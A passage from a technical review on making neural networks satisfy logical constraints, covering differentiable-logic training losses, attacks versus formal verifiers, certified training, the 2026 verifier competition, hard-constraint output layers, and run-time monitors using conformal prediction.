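| | DL2 | 100% | 62.7% | 24.2 ± 10.3% | 29.2% |
| | STL | 100% | 100% | 93.4 ± 9.4% | 6.6% |
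| | QLL | 100% | 100% | 93.4 ± 9.4% | 6.6% |

The Gödel network's own attack found no violation for 94.7% of the digit images, but Marabou found counterexamples for all but 0.4%. On the dice, the network trained with DL2 passed its own attack in 90% of cases but passed verification in only 3.2%, slightly less than the ordinary network. Testing these networks only with the loss that trained them would have overstated how often they satisfy their constraints.

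QLL did best or tied for best on each of the four properties, with a modest loss of accuracy. Accuracy under classification robustness fell from 97.6% to 96.1% on digits and from 87.4% to 85.2% on clothing. But results varied widely between runs. DL2 on digits had a mean of 10.4% and a standard deviation of 21.6% over five runs, which is possible only if one run reached nearly 50% and the other four stayed close to zero. So a lucky run with DL2 can match an average run with QLL. On the dice, the difference between QLL and STL is smaller than either standard deviation, and the test set has only 68 photographs.

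The summary at the start of the paper is more favourable to QLL than the full results. It gives 97.4% verified satisfaction for clothing/footwear, which is the result for hardness p = 1, the best of four settings. The main results use p = 5 and give 87.2%. The ranking stays the same, since even QLL's worst setting is far ahead of DL2 (31.0%) and the best STL setting (28.4%). The summary also says QLL is substantially ahead on every constraint, which overstates the results. For strong robustness, QLL and STL tie on both digits and clothing, with 99.0% each on clothing. The tie is inevitable because this formula is a single comparison, which both logics translate in the same way. On a further dice rule, which forbids reporting both of two opposite faces, QLL reaches 69.7% and STL 73.5% at a setting of 5. With the best setting for each, QLL reaches 82.9% and STL 82.4%.

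Why QLL does better is also unclear. Flinkow and colleagues see the fuzzy logics' poor results as support for shadow-lifting. But product logic has shadow-lifting and still verified 0% on digits, like the other fuzzy logics. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the connectives from that of the range of values. Strong robustness, which has no connectives, suggests that the range matters a lot. DL2's loss stops at zero when the formula holds, while STL's and QLL's continue below zero.

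The networks were deliberately tiny, with two convolutional layers of four and eight channels followed by one hidden layer. Even so, verification took almost nine days of computing, while training took less than four. Flinkow and colleagues call the experiments purely demonstrative and say they don't reflect real applications.

The appendix reports that when Marabou checked the clothing networks for changes half as large as those in training, verified satisfaction rose from 31.0% to 85.6% for DL2 and from 87.2% to 99.8% for QLL. An engineer who needs a guarantee at a certain distance may therefore benefit from training for a larger one.

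### Why attacks and verifiers disagree

The gap comes partly from violations that the attack missed and partly from cases that the verifier could not decide, in proportions that vary by experiment. For QLL on clothing, Marabou verified 87.2% of the images and left 12.0% undecided, so it found counterexamples for less than 1%. The attack's results were correct for nearly all the images, and the gap consists of undecided cases. For QLL on dice, Marabou found counterexamples for about 79% of the photographs and the attack for only about half, so the attack missed many violations.

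A toy network shows how both things happen. It has one input x between −1 and 1, and its output is

> z = ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.5)

The output is 0 when x is negative. It rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls to 0 at x = 1.

Suppose the rule is z ≤ 0.4, which is false for x between 0.4 and 0.6. If PGD starts at x = −0.3, the slope there is zero, so the search never moves and finds no violation. Half of all starting points have this problem. With two random starts, as in the experiments on digits and clothing, the attack would miss the violation about a quarter of the time. Changing the differentiable logic would not help, because the network's own output is flat there. The Gödel network failed its second test for a different reason. Its own loss gave the attack too little gradient to follow, and the attack found the violations at once when it used QLL's loss.

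Suppose the rule is z ≤ 0.6, which is true. The simplest way to try to prove it is *interval bound propagation*, which computes lower and upper bounds for each neuron in turn. ReLU(x) is at most 1 and ReLU(x − 0.5) is at least 0, so z is at most 1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that z ≤ 0.6. The method combines the first neuron's largest value, which requires x = 1, with the second neuron's smallest value, which requires x ≤ 0.5, and no input satisfies both.

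*Linear bound propagation* uses bounds that depend on x. On this range, ReLU(x) is never above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(x − 0.5) is never below the line 0.25 · (x − 0.5). Substituting both lines into the formula for z cancels x and gives z ≤ 0.75, which is better but still not enough.

*Branch and bound* then splits the problem into cases and computes new bounds for each one:

- If x ≤ 0, the first ReLU is off, and z is at most 0.
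- If x ≥ 0, the first ReLU simply passes x on. The second is now at least 0.5 · (x − 0.5), so z is at most x − (x − 0.5), or 0.5.

Both results are below 0.6, which completes the proof. If either case had remained unproven, the verifier would have split it again. In a large network, thousands of neurons may need splitting, and the verifier may run out of time before it finishes.

A network can satisfy a property and still be hard to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe an example from the 2026 competition, in which a program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more neurons that could be either on or off. SuperSimple, an entry that runs PGD and then linear bounds without branching, decided only 52 of the 120 problems in the ReluSplitter set, while the two best verifiers decided all of them.

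### Training on the verifier's bound

During training, PGD gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while a verifier gives an upper bound. *Certified training* reduces the upper bound. If it reaches zero for a region, the property is proved there without any search.

Interval bounds suit this purpose because they take little more work than running the network twice, and they have gradients. But they are loose. For the rule z ≤ 0.6, the toy network has a DL2 loss of 0 at its true worst input, but the interval bound of 1 gives a loss of 0.4. Certified training would keep changing a network that already satisfies the rule, lowering its accuracy. The MTL-IBP method therefore trains on a weighted mixture of the loss from an attack and the loss from interval bounds.

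Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University used this method to train the networks for one of the competition's problem sets. Ladner and colleagues report each network's performance on 10,000 test images. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the competition, had up to 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Images and largest change per pixel | Network | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Timed out |
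| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

These are among the best results for certified robustness, and they show how much accuracy networks still lose to achieve it. At 8/255, a change that people barely notice, the networks classify fewer than 58% of the photographs correctly and are provably robust on about 35%. At 2/255, the wide network looks less robust than the standard one, but timeouts may explain the difference. If every case that timed out were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%.

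In principle, certified training also works for other formulas, by bounding the worst violation of each comparison and combining these bounds with the connectives of a differentiable logic. The result is a valid upper bound on the whole loss as long as a larger violation in one part never lowers that loss. DL2 and QLL meet this condition, but STL does not.

The difficulty comes from rules that contain "or", such as the collision-avoidance rule. Suppose that across a region "left" beats "clear" by x and "right" beats it by −x, with x again between −1 and 1. One of the two turns always scores at least as high as "clear", so the rule holds everywhere in the region. But each comparison fails by 1 at its own worst input, and DL2 multiplies these two bounds to get a loss of 1. Splitting the region at x = 0 fixes this, because in each half one comparison always holds. Robustness needs only "and",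 so it avoids this difficulty, which may be one reason certified training has concentrated on it.

The α,β-CROWN team has already combined certified training with such splitting to make the simulated quadrotor provably stable. In the competition, the two best verifiers decided all 80 problems about this controller, and the property held in 68. No comparable result exists for arbitrary formulas. Flinkow and colleagues named certified training as future work in their drone paper, and their 2026 experiments still relied on attacks.

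### What verifiers can decide now

Thirteen tools entered the 2026 competition. α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points in the main part. It combines linear bounds, computed on a graphics processor, with branch and bound, and it decided 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%). SuperSimple, a less elaborate tool, decided 46%, which suggests how much the more elaborate methods add. Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points and no wrong answers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

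The next table shows how α,β-CROWN did on some of the sets.

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Problems | Proved | Counterexample | No correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu, safety rules | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP, sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGGNet16, large photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
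| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Certified training, chosen for difficulty | not stated | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic signs, binary networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Verification tools have become faster on ACAS Xu since 2017. Some of its problems originally took days or never finished, but three tools can now decide all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes each. Tools can now also check properties that compare two runs of a network, such as monotonicity. Five tools attempted 50 monotonicity problems on ACAS Xu networks, and four of them found a counterexample every time.

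The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet16 is by far the largest network in the table, but it has some problems in which only a single pixel can change. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller but much harder to verify, because they multiply and divide activations, which linear bounds approximate badly.

The safeNLP row is also evidence about training. Its proposers had trained both classifiers with PGD inside the same kind of boxes that the verifiers later checked, yet 61% of the problems had counterexamples. SuperSimple's ordinary attack found all 662 of them, so the training can't have failed to remove them because they were too hard to find.

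Another competition set encodes 3-SAT, a hard logic puzzle, as networks, which shows where the worst-case hardness of verification comes from. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "a or not b or c", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that all conditions hold. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. The first output reaches 1 only if all conditions hold, and the second is positive unless every input is exactly 0 or 1. An input that makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0 therefore solves the puzzle. Four tools decided all 100 networks, which have up to 100 variables, so worst-case hardness doesn't rule out success on many practical problems.

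Verifiers also make mistakes. The competition recorded one wrong answer or invalid counterexample for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Counterexamples are easy to check, but checking a claim that a property holds requires redoing the proof. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT declared all 200 properties true, 77 more than the winner could prove. ACT received full points because no other tool found a counterexample, but it is unknown whether all 200 claims are correct. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that an independent program can check.

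Rounding is another source of doubt. In earlier years the competition accepted counterexamples that broke a limit by a tiny amount, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another was credited with refuting it. Since 2026, the input must obey its limits exactly. If the output breaks the rule only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its answer no longer counts against another tool's proof. This makes the competition fairer, but the rounding problem remains because most verifiers still treat networks as if they computed with exact real numbers. PyRAT, which came third, does account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

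### When the rule holds but the concepts are wrong

Even a correct proof shows only that the network satisfies the formula. The dice rule requires exactly one face from each opposite pair, but it doesn't require those faces to be the visible ones. A network that answered "1, 2 and 3" for every photograph would have a verified satisfaction of 100%. In the QLL study, the prediction loss discouraged this because every photograph was labelled with the correct faces.

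The danger is greater when training has no labels for the individual concepts and relies on a rule to supply their meaning. Reasoning shortcuts, like the swapped 1s and 2s in pairs of digits that add up to 3, then become possible. The dice rule allows them too. A network that reads every 1 as a 6 and every 6 as a 1 never reports two opposite faces, so it obeys the rule. It could also exchange whole pairs, such as 1 and 6 with 2 and 5. There are 48 ways of naming the faces that keep opposite faces opposite, and only one is right. A better logic or a faster verifier can't tell them apart, because the rule holds under all 48.

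More information about the data can rule out the wrong readings. If somebody labelled each photograph with the total number of visible pips, a network that swapped 1 and 6 would get the totals wrong, because the eight possible combinations of faces all have different totals (6, 7, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14 and 15). The total doesn't help with the pairs of digits, so somebody would have to label at least one of the digits directly.

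## Can a constraint be built into the network so that every output satisfies it?

Many rules about a single input and its output can be built into the network. The usual way is to add a *hard-constraint layer*, a final layer that turns any forbidden output into an allowed one.

A logical loss can't guarantee that every output satisfies a constraint, because it is used only during training. If a network trained with DL2 still scores "clear" highest when an intruder is 0.8 km away, nothing in the running system corrects the advice. Even during training, the loss only penalizes violations, so the network may learn to break the rule on a few inputs if that makes it more accurate elsewhere. A layer that enforces the rule doesn't allow this trade-off.

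### Projecting the scores

The most direct correction is a *projection*, which replaces a forbidden output with the nearest allowed one. At 0.8 km the network scores clear 2.0, left 1.5 and right 0.5, and the rule requires at least one turn to score as high as "clear". There are two ways to achieve this:

- For left ≥ clear, the nearest scores are 1.75 for both, with "right" unchanged. Each of the two scores moves by 0.25, so the distance is √(0.25² + 0.25²), or about 0.35.
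- For right ≥ clear, the nearest scores are 1.25 for both, at a distance of about 1.06.

The layer picks the nearer one. Ties go to the turn, so the advice becomes "left". The layer does nothing beyond 1 km, because the program has the distance and can test the precondition first.

Each option alone defines a *convex* set of outputs, meaning that every point on the straight line between two allowed outputs is also allowed. The "or" joins the two sets into one that is not convex. For example, the scores clear 2, left 2, right 0 are allowed, and so are clear 2, left 0, right 2, but their midpoint, clear 2, left 1, right 1, breaks the rule.

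The projection can jump here, whereas projection onto a closed convex set is continuous. Suppose "clear" scores 2.0, "left" 1.51 and "right" 1.49. The layer moves "left" and "clear" to 1.755. If a slight change in the intruder's heading swaps the scores of the two turns, the layer raises "right" instead, and the corrected score for "left" drops from 1.755 to 1.49. Any network that picks the action with the highest score can switch abruptly between turns, but here the scores jump too.

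The layer could avoid the jump with a less exact correction that lowers "clear" to the score of the better turn and leaves the turns alone. At 0.8 km this gives 1.5 for "clear" and moves the output by 0.5 instead of 0.35, but the corrected output varies continuously with the scores. Some rules make a jump unavoidable. If a speed must be at most 10 or at least 20, the allowed values form two separate pieces, so any correction that leaves allowed speeds unchanged has to jump somewhere between 10 and 20.

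### Rules about labels

Many rules concern true-or-false labels, such as "a cat is an animal". In *CCN+*, Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues describe a layer that accepts any propositional formula over a network's labels. The network gives each label a number between 0 and 1, and the layer moves each number into the interval that the rules permit. If "cat" has 0.8 and "animal" has 0.3, the layer raises "animal" to 0.8, the lower limit set by the rule.

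Driving videos provide a realistic test. *ROAD-R* (2022) introduced 243 rules for them, such as "nothing is both a pedestrian and a cyclist", and reports that one ordinary model's predictions violated the rules at least 92% of the time. *PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024), which presents a software package for layers that enforce such rules, reports that CCN+ removed the violations and raised the detection score from 0.288 to 0.303, where 1 is perfect.

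Correcting labels one at a time can give a poor result. Suppose a network assigns a shape a 60% probability of being yellow and 40% of being blue and, independently, a 90% probability of being a square and 10% of being a circle. The rule is that yellow shapes are circles.

| Combination | Network's probability | Allowed? | Probability after removing forbidden combinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
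| Yellow square | 54% | no | 0% |
| Blue square | 36% | yes | 78% |
| Yellow circle | 6% | yes | 13% |
| Blue circle | 4% | yes | 9% |

If a layer fixes the colour first, it keeps "yellow" and must then output "circle", although the network gave "square" a probability of 90%. If it fixes the shape first, it outputs a blue square, the most probable allowed combination.

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, avoid this problem by treating the combinations together. Their layer, SPL, computes the last column of the table:

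> p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here q is the network's probability for the combination y, c is 1 if y satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't, and Z is the total probability of the allowed combinations, 0.46 in the example. To avoid listing every combination, SPL compiles the formula into a *circuit*, a graph of sums and products in which many combinations share partial results. Unlike DeepProbLog, SPL can use a q in which the labels depend on one another. The calculation takes time proportional to the size of the circuits, but for some formulas the circuit is very large.

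One test of SPL used maps from the computer game Warcraft II, divided into a 12 by 12 grid in which each square has a weight. The network had to predict the path with the lowest total weight from one corner to the opposite one. An ordinary network predicted a valid path on 56.9% of the maps. Training with semantic loss raised this to 61.2%, and SPL reached 100%. SPL predicted exactly the right path on 78.2% of the maps, compared with 59.4% for semantic loss. SPL was also tested on 12 data sets with hierarchies of classes. It predicted the whole set of labels correctly more often than a predecessor of CCN+ on 11 of them and about as often on the other.

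*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026), a more recent layer, handles larger problems by giving up the joint calculation. It projects probabilities onto a union of convex sets, one for each permitted winner. In the running example, it changes clear 55%, left 33% and right 12% to 44%, 44% and 12%, with a tiny margin in favour of "left". Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that the winner is always the permitted option to which the network gave the highest probability. For a single choice, the advice is therefore the same as crossing out "clear" and taking the best remaining option. The projection is useful because it has a gradient, so training can include it.

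When there are several choices, CASPER makes them in an order that the user specifies. To ensure that it never reaches a choice with no allowed option left, a program derives extra rules before training. For example, if yellow shapes must be circles and small shapes must be squares, no yellow shape can be small. The program adds this rule so that the layer never picks both "yellow" and "small" before it chooses the shape. The time needed to derive the extra rules can grow exponentially with the number of earlier choices that the rules tie to a single later one.

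On Warcraft maps of 30 by 30 squares, CASPER always produced a valid path, while no other method did so more than 6.4% of the time. The exact methods exceeded the time limit of 5 seconds per training example. Ahmed and colleagues had completed the 12 by 12 maps with SPL, but Konathala and colleagues report that it timed out even on those, so part of SPL's failure comes from their time limit and the way they wrote the formula. The two layers' published accuracies on those smaller maps are almost the same (78.7% and 78.2%). The result on the larger maps is better evidence that CASPER scales.

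### Rules about numbers

The Disjunctive Refinement Layer (DRL), from Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Beyond the convexity assumption*, accepts any combination of linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". The collision-avoidance rule has this form. DRL corrects one number at a time, moving each to the nearest value that the rules allow given the numbers already settled. Like CASPER, it derives extra rules beforehand so that an allowed value always remains. The result always satisfies the formula, but it depends on the order:

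| Method | Clear | Left | Right | Distance moved | Advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact projection | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.5 | 0.35 | left |
| DRL, order left, right, clear | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | left |
| DRL, order clear, right, left | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | left |
| DRL, order clear, left, right | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | right |

In the last row, "clear" stays at 2.0, and "left" stays at 1.5 because "right" can still satisfy the rule. When the layer reaches "right", no other score can change, so it raises "right" from 0.5 to 2.0. The aircraft then makes the turn the network rated lowest.

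The order can matter even more for a rule like "if there is a person, brake". A layer that sets "person" first must turn on the brake whenever the network detects a person. If the layer sets "brake" first and the network predicts no braking, the layer satisfies the rule by removing the detected person from the output. The designer should therefore put the "if" part first.

Stoian and Giunchiglia tested DRL on programs that generate artificial tables of data, such as records of house sales. One rule required houses in two postcodes to cost more than $400,000. They paired each of five generators with each of five data sets. Without DRL, more than half of the generated rows broke a rule in 13 of the 25 pairings, and every row did in five. With DRL, no row broke a rule, and generating 1,000 rows still took less than a quarter of a second on average. Classifiers trained on the corrected rows also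 usually did better on real data.

DRL was less successful as a correction for predictions. In *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026) generated random rules and matching data. Networks with DRL had larger errors than networks without it, and the gap widened as the rules became more complex. The preparation step ran out of time above two conditions per variable.

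*A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) extends SPL's idea to continuous outputs, such as positions, with the Probabilistic Algebraic Layer (PAL). The network produces a probability density, and PAL sets it to zero wherever the rule is false and rescales the rest so that it adds up to 1. The rescaling requires an integral over the allowed region, which is very hard to compute in general. PAL makes it manageable by using polynomials for the density and linear inequalities for the rule. It cuts the region into simplices (triangles, in two dimensions), over which polynomials can be integrated exactly with a formula. PAL does this once, before training, and reuses the stored integrals for each new input, because only the polynomial's coefficients change.

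In their main test, the network was given five points on the path of a pedestrian, cyclist or car on the Stanford campus and predicted where the person or vehicle would go. The researchers marked buildings and other obstacles on the map as forbidden. PAL gave forbidden places a probability of exactly 0. A standard network that combined several bell curves gave them 14% to 21% on average, and DeepSeaProbLog, which puts the rule into the training objective, gave them 36% to 49%. PAL also assigned a higher likelihood to the positions that people and vehicles reached.

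These predictions had only two dimensions, and the computation needed for the integrals grows quickly as dimensions are added. PAL's guarantee also covers the distribution but not its average. If a cyclist may pass a building on either side, the average of the two predicted positions can lie inside the building. A system that needs a single position should therefore draw one from the distribution or take the most likely one.

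### What the guarantee covers

A hard-constraint layer guarantees that the output satisfies the rule for every input, including inputs unlike any in the training data, without needing a verifier. The proof covers only the last step, which turns any scores into allowed ones. The layer therefore works the same way on a network of any size, unlike a verifier. The difficulty depends on how complex the rule is.

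The layer has to evaluate the rule from one input and its output, so it can't enforce monotonicity or fairness, which compare two runs. It doesn't provide local robustness either, because the rule may allow both outputs when a small change in the pixels turns "coat" into "boot". A lookup table could force the right label near each stored training image, but it wouldn't help with new images. The layer can even make the scores less stable where the projection is discontinuous.

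An output can satisfy the constraint and still be wrong. CASPER's paths on the 30 by 30 maps were always valid, but only 12.1% of them were optimal. In another of its tests, a network must read up to 1,024 handwritten digits and give their sum. A network that reads 99.5% of digits correctly gets all 1,024 right only about 0.6% of the time. A layer can make the sum match the digits the network read, but the rule doesn't show which digit was misread. A layer also can't rule out reasoning shortcuts because, as *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) points out, several assignments of labels to concepts may satisfy all the constraints.

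The formula must also describe what the engineer wants. In the Warcraft tests, CASPER's formula described a walk from square to square that could visit a square twice, so the researchers removed loops before scoring the paths. The proofs use exact real numbers, while computers round. For a strict inequality such as x > 0, Stoian and Giunchiglia require x to be at least some small ε, which the programmer must choose with rounding in mind.

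### Adding the layer before or after training

An engineer can add a constraint layer to a trained network, or install it before training so that gradients pass through it. Stoian and colleagues designed PiShield for both uses. Adding the layer after training requires only the network's outputs, so it works for people who cannot change the network.

Konathala and colleagues compared the two on the Warcraft maps:

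| Use of CASPER | Cheapest path, 12 × 12 | Valid path, 12 × 12 | Cheapest path, 30 × 30 | Valid path, 30 × 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 59.7% | 62.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| In training, then removed | 57.8% | 60.5% | 5.7% | 9.4% |
| Added after training | 78.3% | 100% | 11.5% | 100% |
| In training and afterwards | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% | 100% |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from having the layer in place when the network is used. Training through it as well adds about half a percentage point, which is within the variation between runs. The second row is more surprising, because it suggests that a network trained through the layer hardly learns the rule.

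The running example shows how this can happen. The projection replaces the scores of "left" and "clear" with their average, 1.75. Suppose "left" is the right answer. At the corrected scores, the gradient of the prediction loss is −0.56 for "left" and +0.44 for "clear". The backward pass through the layer gives both raw scores the mean of these gradients, −0.06. Training therefore raises both scores by the same small amount, and "clear" stays 0.5 ahead of "left" in the raw output. Without the layer, the gradients would be −0.67 and +0.55, which would soon close the gap.

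Konathala and colleagues prove that their layer loses gradients in this way. To compensate, they add a penalty on the squared distance between the raw and corrected outputs, which raises "left" and lowers "clear". They used this penalty in the experiments in the table, and the layer was evidently still necessary.

SPL removes the pressure to obey the rule for a different reason. If y is the right combination, the training loss is

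> −log q(y | x) + log Z(x)

so a larger Z, which means more probability on allowed combinations, makes the loss *higher*. In the example with shapes, suppose the right answer is a blue square. Moving probability from the blue circle, which is allowed, to the yellow square, which is forbidden, would lower the loss. This does no harm while the layer is in place, because the layer removes the yellow square anyway. But nobody should train a network this way and then remove the layer to save time.

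Buleshnyi and colleagues also found that correction after training worked well. They compared networks trained through CCN+ with ordinary networks whose outputs an exact solver then corrected by changing as few labels as possible. With two conditions per variable, CCN+ improved accuracy by 1.0 percentage points and the solver improved it by 3.9. In a separate test with 16,000 training examples, CCN+ lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, while the solver raised it by 1.7. The solver also finds better corrections than CCN+ does, so these results don't isolate the effect of correcting outputs after training instead of during it.

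A third network in that study predicted the labels one at a time, basing each prediction on the earlier ones. It was trained without the rules, but it improved accuracy by 7.5 points, and its outputs broke the rules in only 1.1% of cases, compared with 10.5% for the ordinary network. For an engineer with plenty of data, a more expressive network plus a repair step may be better than training with a constraint layer.

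Giunchiglia and colleagues take the opposite view and adapt the prediction loss to CCN+ so that the network learns to use the rules. They report better results than ordinary networks on 19 data sets, but that comparison alone doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from training through the layer and how much from correcting the outputs.

### One formula as both loss and layer

The same formula can serve as a training loss and as a constraint on the output. In the *ROAD-R* experiments, the best model used the driving rules as a loss during training and to correct its outputs afterwards. Its outputs satisfied every rule, and it scored 31.81 for detection, compared with 30.78 for the same model without the rules. SPL's compiled circuit also supports both uses, because semantic loss is −log Z and the layer divides by Z.

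The distance by which a projection moves the output can also serve as a loss, and it is zero exactly when the rule holds. In the running example, however, this distance depends only on "left" and "clear", so "right" gets no gradient. The "or" behaves like a plain minimum, which brings back the shadowing that DL2 and QLL were meant to avoid. An engineer who wants both "left" and "right" to get a gradient can keep the projection as the layer and use QLL as the loss. Flinkow and colleagues note that their losses can complement architectures with constraint layers.

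DL2's loss then has to apply to the raw scores, before the layer. After the layer, every output satisfies the rule, so the loss would always be zero and the network would learn nothing from it. Applying the loss to the raw scores trains the network to produce allowed outputs itself. This is still useful because the layer replaces a disallowed output with the nearest allowed one, which may not be the right one.

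Not every formula can be used as both a loss and a layer. DL2 can turn a rule into a loss even if the rule multiplies two outputs, but the DRL and PAL layers accept only linear inequalities. Vehicle doesn't produce layers from a specification, so for now someone has to rewrite the rule in the layer's own format. Robustness, monotonicity and fairness can be used as losses but not as layers, because they compare outputs on two inputs and a layer has access to only one.

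## Can a constraint be checked, and a bad output corrected, while the system runs?

A hard-constraint layer can enforce only rules that depend on a single input and its output. For other rules, engineers can add a *run-time monitor*, a program that checks a property of the system's inputs and outputs while it is in use. Flinkow and colleagues raised the problem in 2023 that a trained network can't use its training constraints to check its predictions, and a monitor is one way to solve it.

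### What a monitor can decide

The 1 km rule is the easiest case. The monitor reads the distance and the three scores, makes two comparisons and knows at once whether the advice is allowed. It needs no differentiable logic, because nothing is being trained and a plain true or false will do. It also works with the rounded numbers that the running program produced, so it avoids the mismatch between exact and rounded arithmetic that troubles verifiers. Other properties need more than one evaluation:

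| Kind of property | What the monitor needs | What it can establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule about one input and its output | the formula | whether this output obeys the rule |
| Local robustness | a proof or a statistical test around the current input | whether nearby inputs would get the same output |
| Rule about the future | a forecast | a probable answer, until the time is up |
| Relation between two runs | a second run | whether this pair of runs obeys the rule |

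Proving local robustness around each new input is usually too slow, because a verifier may take minutes over one image while a controller may have to act several times a second. A statistical test is faster. If 3,000 random changes to an image leave its class unchanged, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of such changes would alter it. But the test doesn't rule out the rare changes that an attacker looks for.

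Relational properties such as robustness compare two runs, and the second run may never happen. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that stores every past decision and compares each new one with them. If two similar inputs got different outputs, it raises an alarm and shows the earlier cases to a person. An alarm proves that the network is not globally robust, but the monitor cannot rule out violations in pairs that have not occurred. It does not use the network's internal structure, so it worked on networks with more than 350 million parameters, taking between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per decision. It found violations in nearly all the models tested, including image classifiers trained to be robust.

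If the monitor can run the network, it can sometimes create the missing run. For example, it can check a loan decision for fairness with respect to a yes-or-no feature by flipping that feature and running the network again. Comparing the two outputs shows whether the feature changed the decision for that applicant. The monitor can't check global robustness this way, because each input has infinitely many neighbours.

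### Forecasts with a margin

To check a rule such as "the aircraft stay at least 1 km apart for the next 20 seconds", a monitor has to predict where the aircraft will be. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) uses the predictor's past errors to decide how much to trust its predictions. This method, called *conformal prediction*, works with any predictor.

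Suppose we have records of 99 earlier flights that were not used to train the predictor. For each flight, we subtract the real margin from the forecast margin, so a positive error means the forecast was too optimistic. We take the 95th smallest of the 99 errors, say 0.15 km. The monitor accepts a new flight only if its forecast margin is above 0.15 km, which means a forecast smallest distance of more than 1.15 km.

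If the new flight comes from the same source as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the 95th smallest old error is therefore 95%. In general, with K earlier runs and a permitted failure rate δ, the margin is the error in place

> ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For δ = 5% this takes at least 19 runs. With fewer, the formula points beyond the end of the list and the margin is infinite.

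Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 that had to stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds. With δ = 5% and 5,680 calibration flights, the error was within the margin on 96 of 100 test flights, and none of the flights the monitor accepted broke the rule. In a driving simulator, with 200 calibration runs, the error was within the margin on 95 of 100 test runs for each of two lane-keeping controllers, and the monitor wrongly accepted one run.

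The promise is weaker than it looks because it covers all new flights together, including those that the monitor rejects. If the monitor accepts only one flight in ten, half of the accepted flights could be unsafe without breaking the promise, since they would make up only 5% of all flights.

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters. Its monitor estimates distances and other safety quantities from overhead images of traffic, drawn from recordings by the self-driving car company Waymo. It then determines whether it can certify that a rule held over the last 0.4 seconds. The table shows results for the better of the paper's two designs at a permitted failure rate of 10%. The paper classes three rules, s, τ and h, as safety-critical.

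| Rule | Moments when it was true | Moments certified | Unsafe moments wrongly certified | Certified with a guarantee for the whole scene |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front clearance | 100% | 96.9% | – | 64.1% |
| Rule s | 96% | 85.0% | 31.9% | 52.0% |
| Rule τ | 62% | 32.6% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Rule h | 40% | 21.2% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| s, τ and h together | 34% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

For rule s, the monitor certified nearly a third of the unsafe moments as safe. It still met its guarantee easily, because unsafe moments were so rare that these errors made up only about 1.3% of all moments. The last column uses a stronger guarantee, which covers every moment of an 8.8-second scene at once. With this guarantee, the monitor issued no wrong certificates, but it could hardly ever certify rules τ and h, even when they were true.

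An average can also hide poor forecasts for a dangerous kind of situation. Suppose 90% of cars at a junction turn and 10% go straight on. A margin that covers 99% of the forecast errors for turning cars reaches 95% overall even if it covers only 59% for cars going straight on. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) calculates a separate interval for each kind of behaviour, so that accurate forecasts for one can't compensate for bad forecasts for another. This requires enough earlier runs of each kind, which are hardest to get for rare behaviours.

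### When the data change

The ranking argument fails if the new flight differs systematically from the old ones. In a simple example from *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) increased the random noise in an aircraft's altitude by a sixth after calibration, and the ordinary margin no longer reached its target of 80%.

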